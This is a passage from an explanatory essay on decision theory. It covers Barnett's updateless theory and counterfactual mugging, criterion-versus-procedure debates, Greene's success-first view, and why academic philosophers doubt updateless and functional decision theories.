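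Barnett's theory is also updateless, but the agent ignores only what she has observed since her policy came into existence. In his version of counterfactual mugging, she is asked to pay $5 if a coin lands tails, and gets $1,000,000 on heads if she would have paid on tails. If she took the observed tails as given, she would refuse. Barnett's theory has her ignore that observation, so paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = $499,997.50, and she pays. He concedes that he has no compelling argument for this approach in counterfactual mugging, and relies instead on Parfit's desert, where the same approach gets the agent rescued. By his rule, she would apparently refuse if the coin had landed before anyone designed her, unlike an updateless agent who still gave heads a credence of one half.

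An agent shouldn't always act as though she had followed the best plan. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get a $100 discount if you preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. You can't remember whether you preregistered, and your credence that you did is p. Joining is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so you should join only if p is at least one half. Barnett gets this answer by excluding from your present policy any past acts you are unsure about. If you instead carried out your part of the best plan, you would join even if you were almost certain you hadn't preregistered.

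### What is a decision theory for?

People who agree about all the causal arrows can still disagree about which act is rational, partly because they want different things from a decision theory. Academic philosophers usually want a *criterion* for what makes an act rational. A *procedure* is the method an agent uses to choose. The best procedure may not always pick the acts that satisfy the criterion. For example, by the causal criterion, it is rational to build an agent that takes one box if a predictor will examine the agent later. Someone can therefore think that taking both boxes is rational and still refuse to build a machine that takes both.

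MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares compare a procedure with two criteria as if all three were rivals. Some defenders reply that a good decision is the same for brains and computers, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. That seems right, but a critic can accept it and still distinguish between what makes an act rational and which method would be best to have, for both brains and computers.

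A defender needs a criterion of her own to compete with the causal one. One candidate is that an act is rational only if the procedure with the best expected results over the agent's whole life would choose it. Greene calls theories based on this kind of idea *success-first*, and includes Gauthier's, McClennen's and Meacham's among them.

Greene takes Schelling's work on coordination as a model. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. A large majority say heads, so they match more than half the time. According to standard game theory, the two answers are equally good, so players should pick at random and win only half the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, however people justify it.

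In his own experiments on decision theories, Greene imagines a situation in which the agent's beliefs about her problem are accurate, so a predictor she considers 99% reliable really is that reliable. He also assumes that agents have unlimited ability to calculate. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every such test, so he takes the rational act to be the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the problem at hand.

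Some defenders of functional decision theory see it as a success-first theory, and Greene thinks it might avoid his difficulty with Meacham's initial credences, since it doesn't depend on where the agent is in time. But Greene's test doesn't clearly favor it, because the result depends on the choice of experiment, which a preference for success doesn't settle. An experiment that assigns theories to individual agents is much like the one that would supply data for the updateless causal theory. If the experimenter changes one twin's theory and leaves the other's alone, the twin who defects gets 1 more than she would by cooperating. If the experimenter changes both twins' theories, because otherwise they would no longer be twins, cooperators get 2 each and defectors get 1 each.

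### Why many philosophers were not convinced

Hilary Greaves, the Oxford philosopher who supervised Barnett's thesis, said in a podcast interview that nobody had written up the timeless, updateless and functional theories nearly as precisely as the causal and evidential ones. She therefore couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one. MacDermott and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the newer theories, also say that the updateless and functional ones lack formal definitions. According to the forum comment that credits McClennen and Spohn, people also switch between different senses of "updateless decision theory".

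Defenders can point out that the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's paper. Barnett, who rejects functional decision theory because it relies on impossible suppositions, concedes that philosophers have no agreed analysis of causation either and don't consider that fatal to causal decision theory. Dai accepts much of the criticism. He has said that he and others couldn't find a rigorous version of updateless decision theory without serious open problems. He considers it more a promising research direction than a finished theory. He was surprised that academics hadn't taken up the combination of updatelessness and logical links. One academic reader answered that decision theory has many other open questions and he had seen no good case for paying in counterfactual mugging.

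Dai is also unsure whether a person should pay, although he is more confident that people should build artificial agents that pay. He is unsure because people are partly selfish, and his theory can't represent selfishness. If he is right, some of the disagreement would disappear once each side said whether it was advising a person or designing an agent.

Another response is to read the newer theories as theories of commitment and use ordinary decision theory to judge which acts are rational. On this reading, you resolve to do, from now on, whatever it would have been best to commit yourself to beforehand. Causal theorists can accept this advice, just as they accept binding yourself before a prediction. It also removes the main weakness of resolute choice, since one general resolution covers deals that nobody warned you about. Whether people could keep such a resolution when faced with the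 bomb in MacAskill's example is a psychological question.

The resolution can't affect a predictor who examined you before you made it. According to the proposal, probably nobody has yet predicted people closely enough for this to matter. This is reasonable practical advice, but it doesn't cover a prediction made before you were born. The resolution also doesn't determine what else would have been different if you had chosen differently. An agent who has made the resolution and then plays against the matching program from another planet still has to decide whether that program's choice depends on hers.
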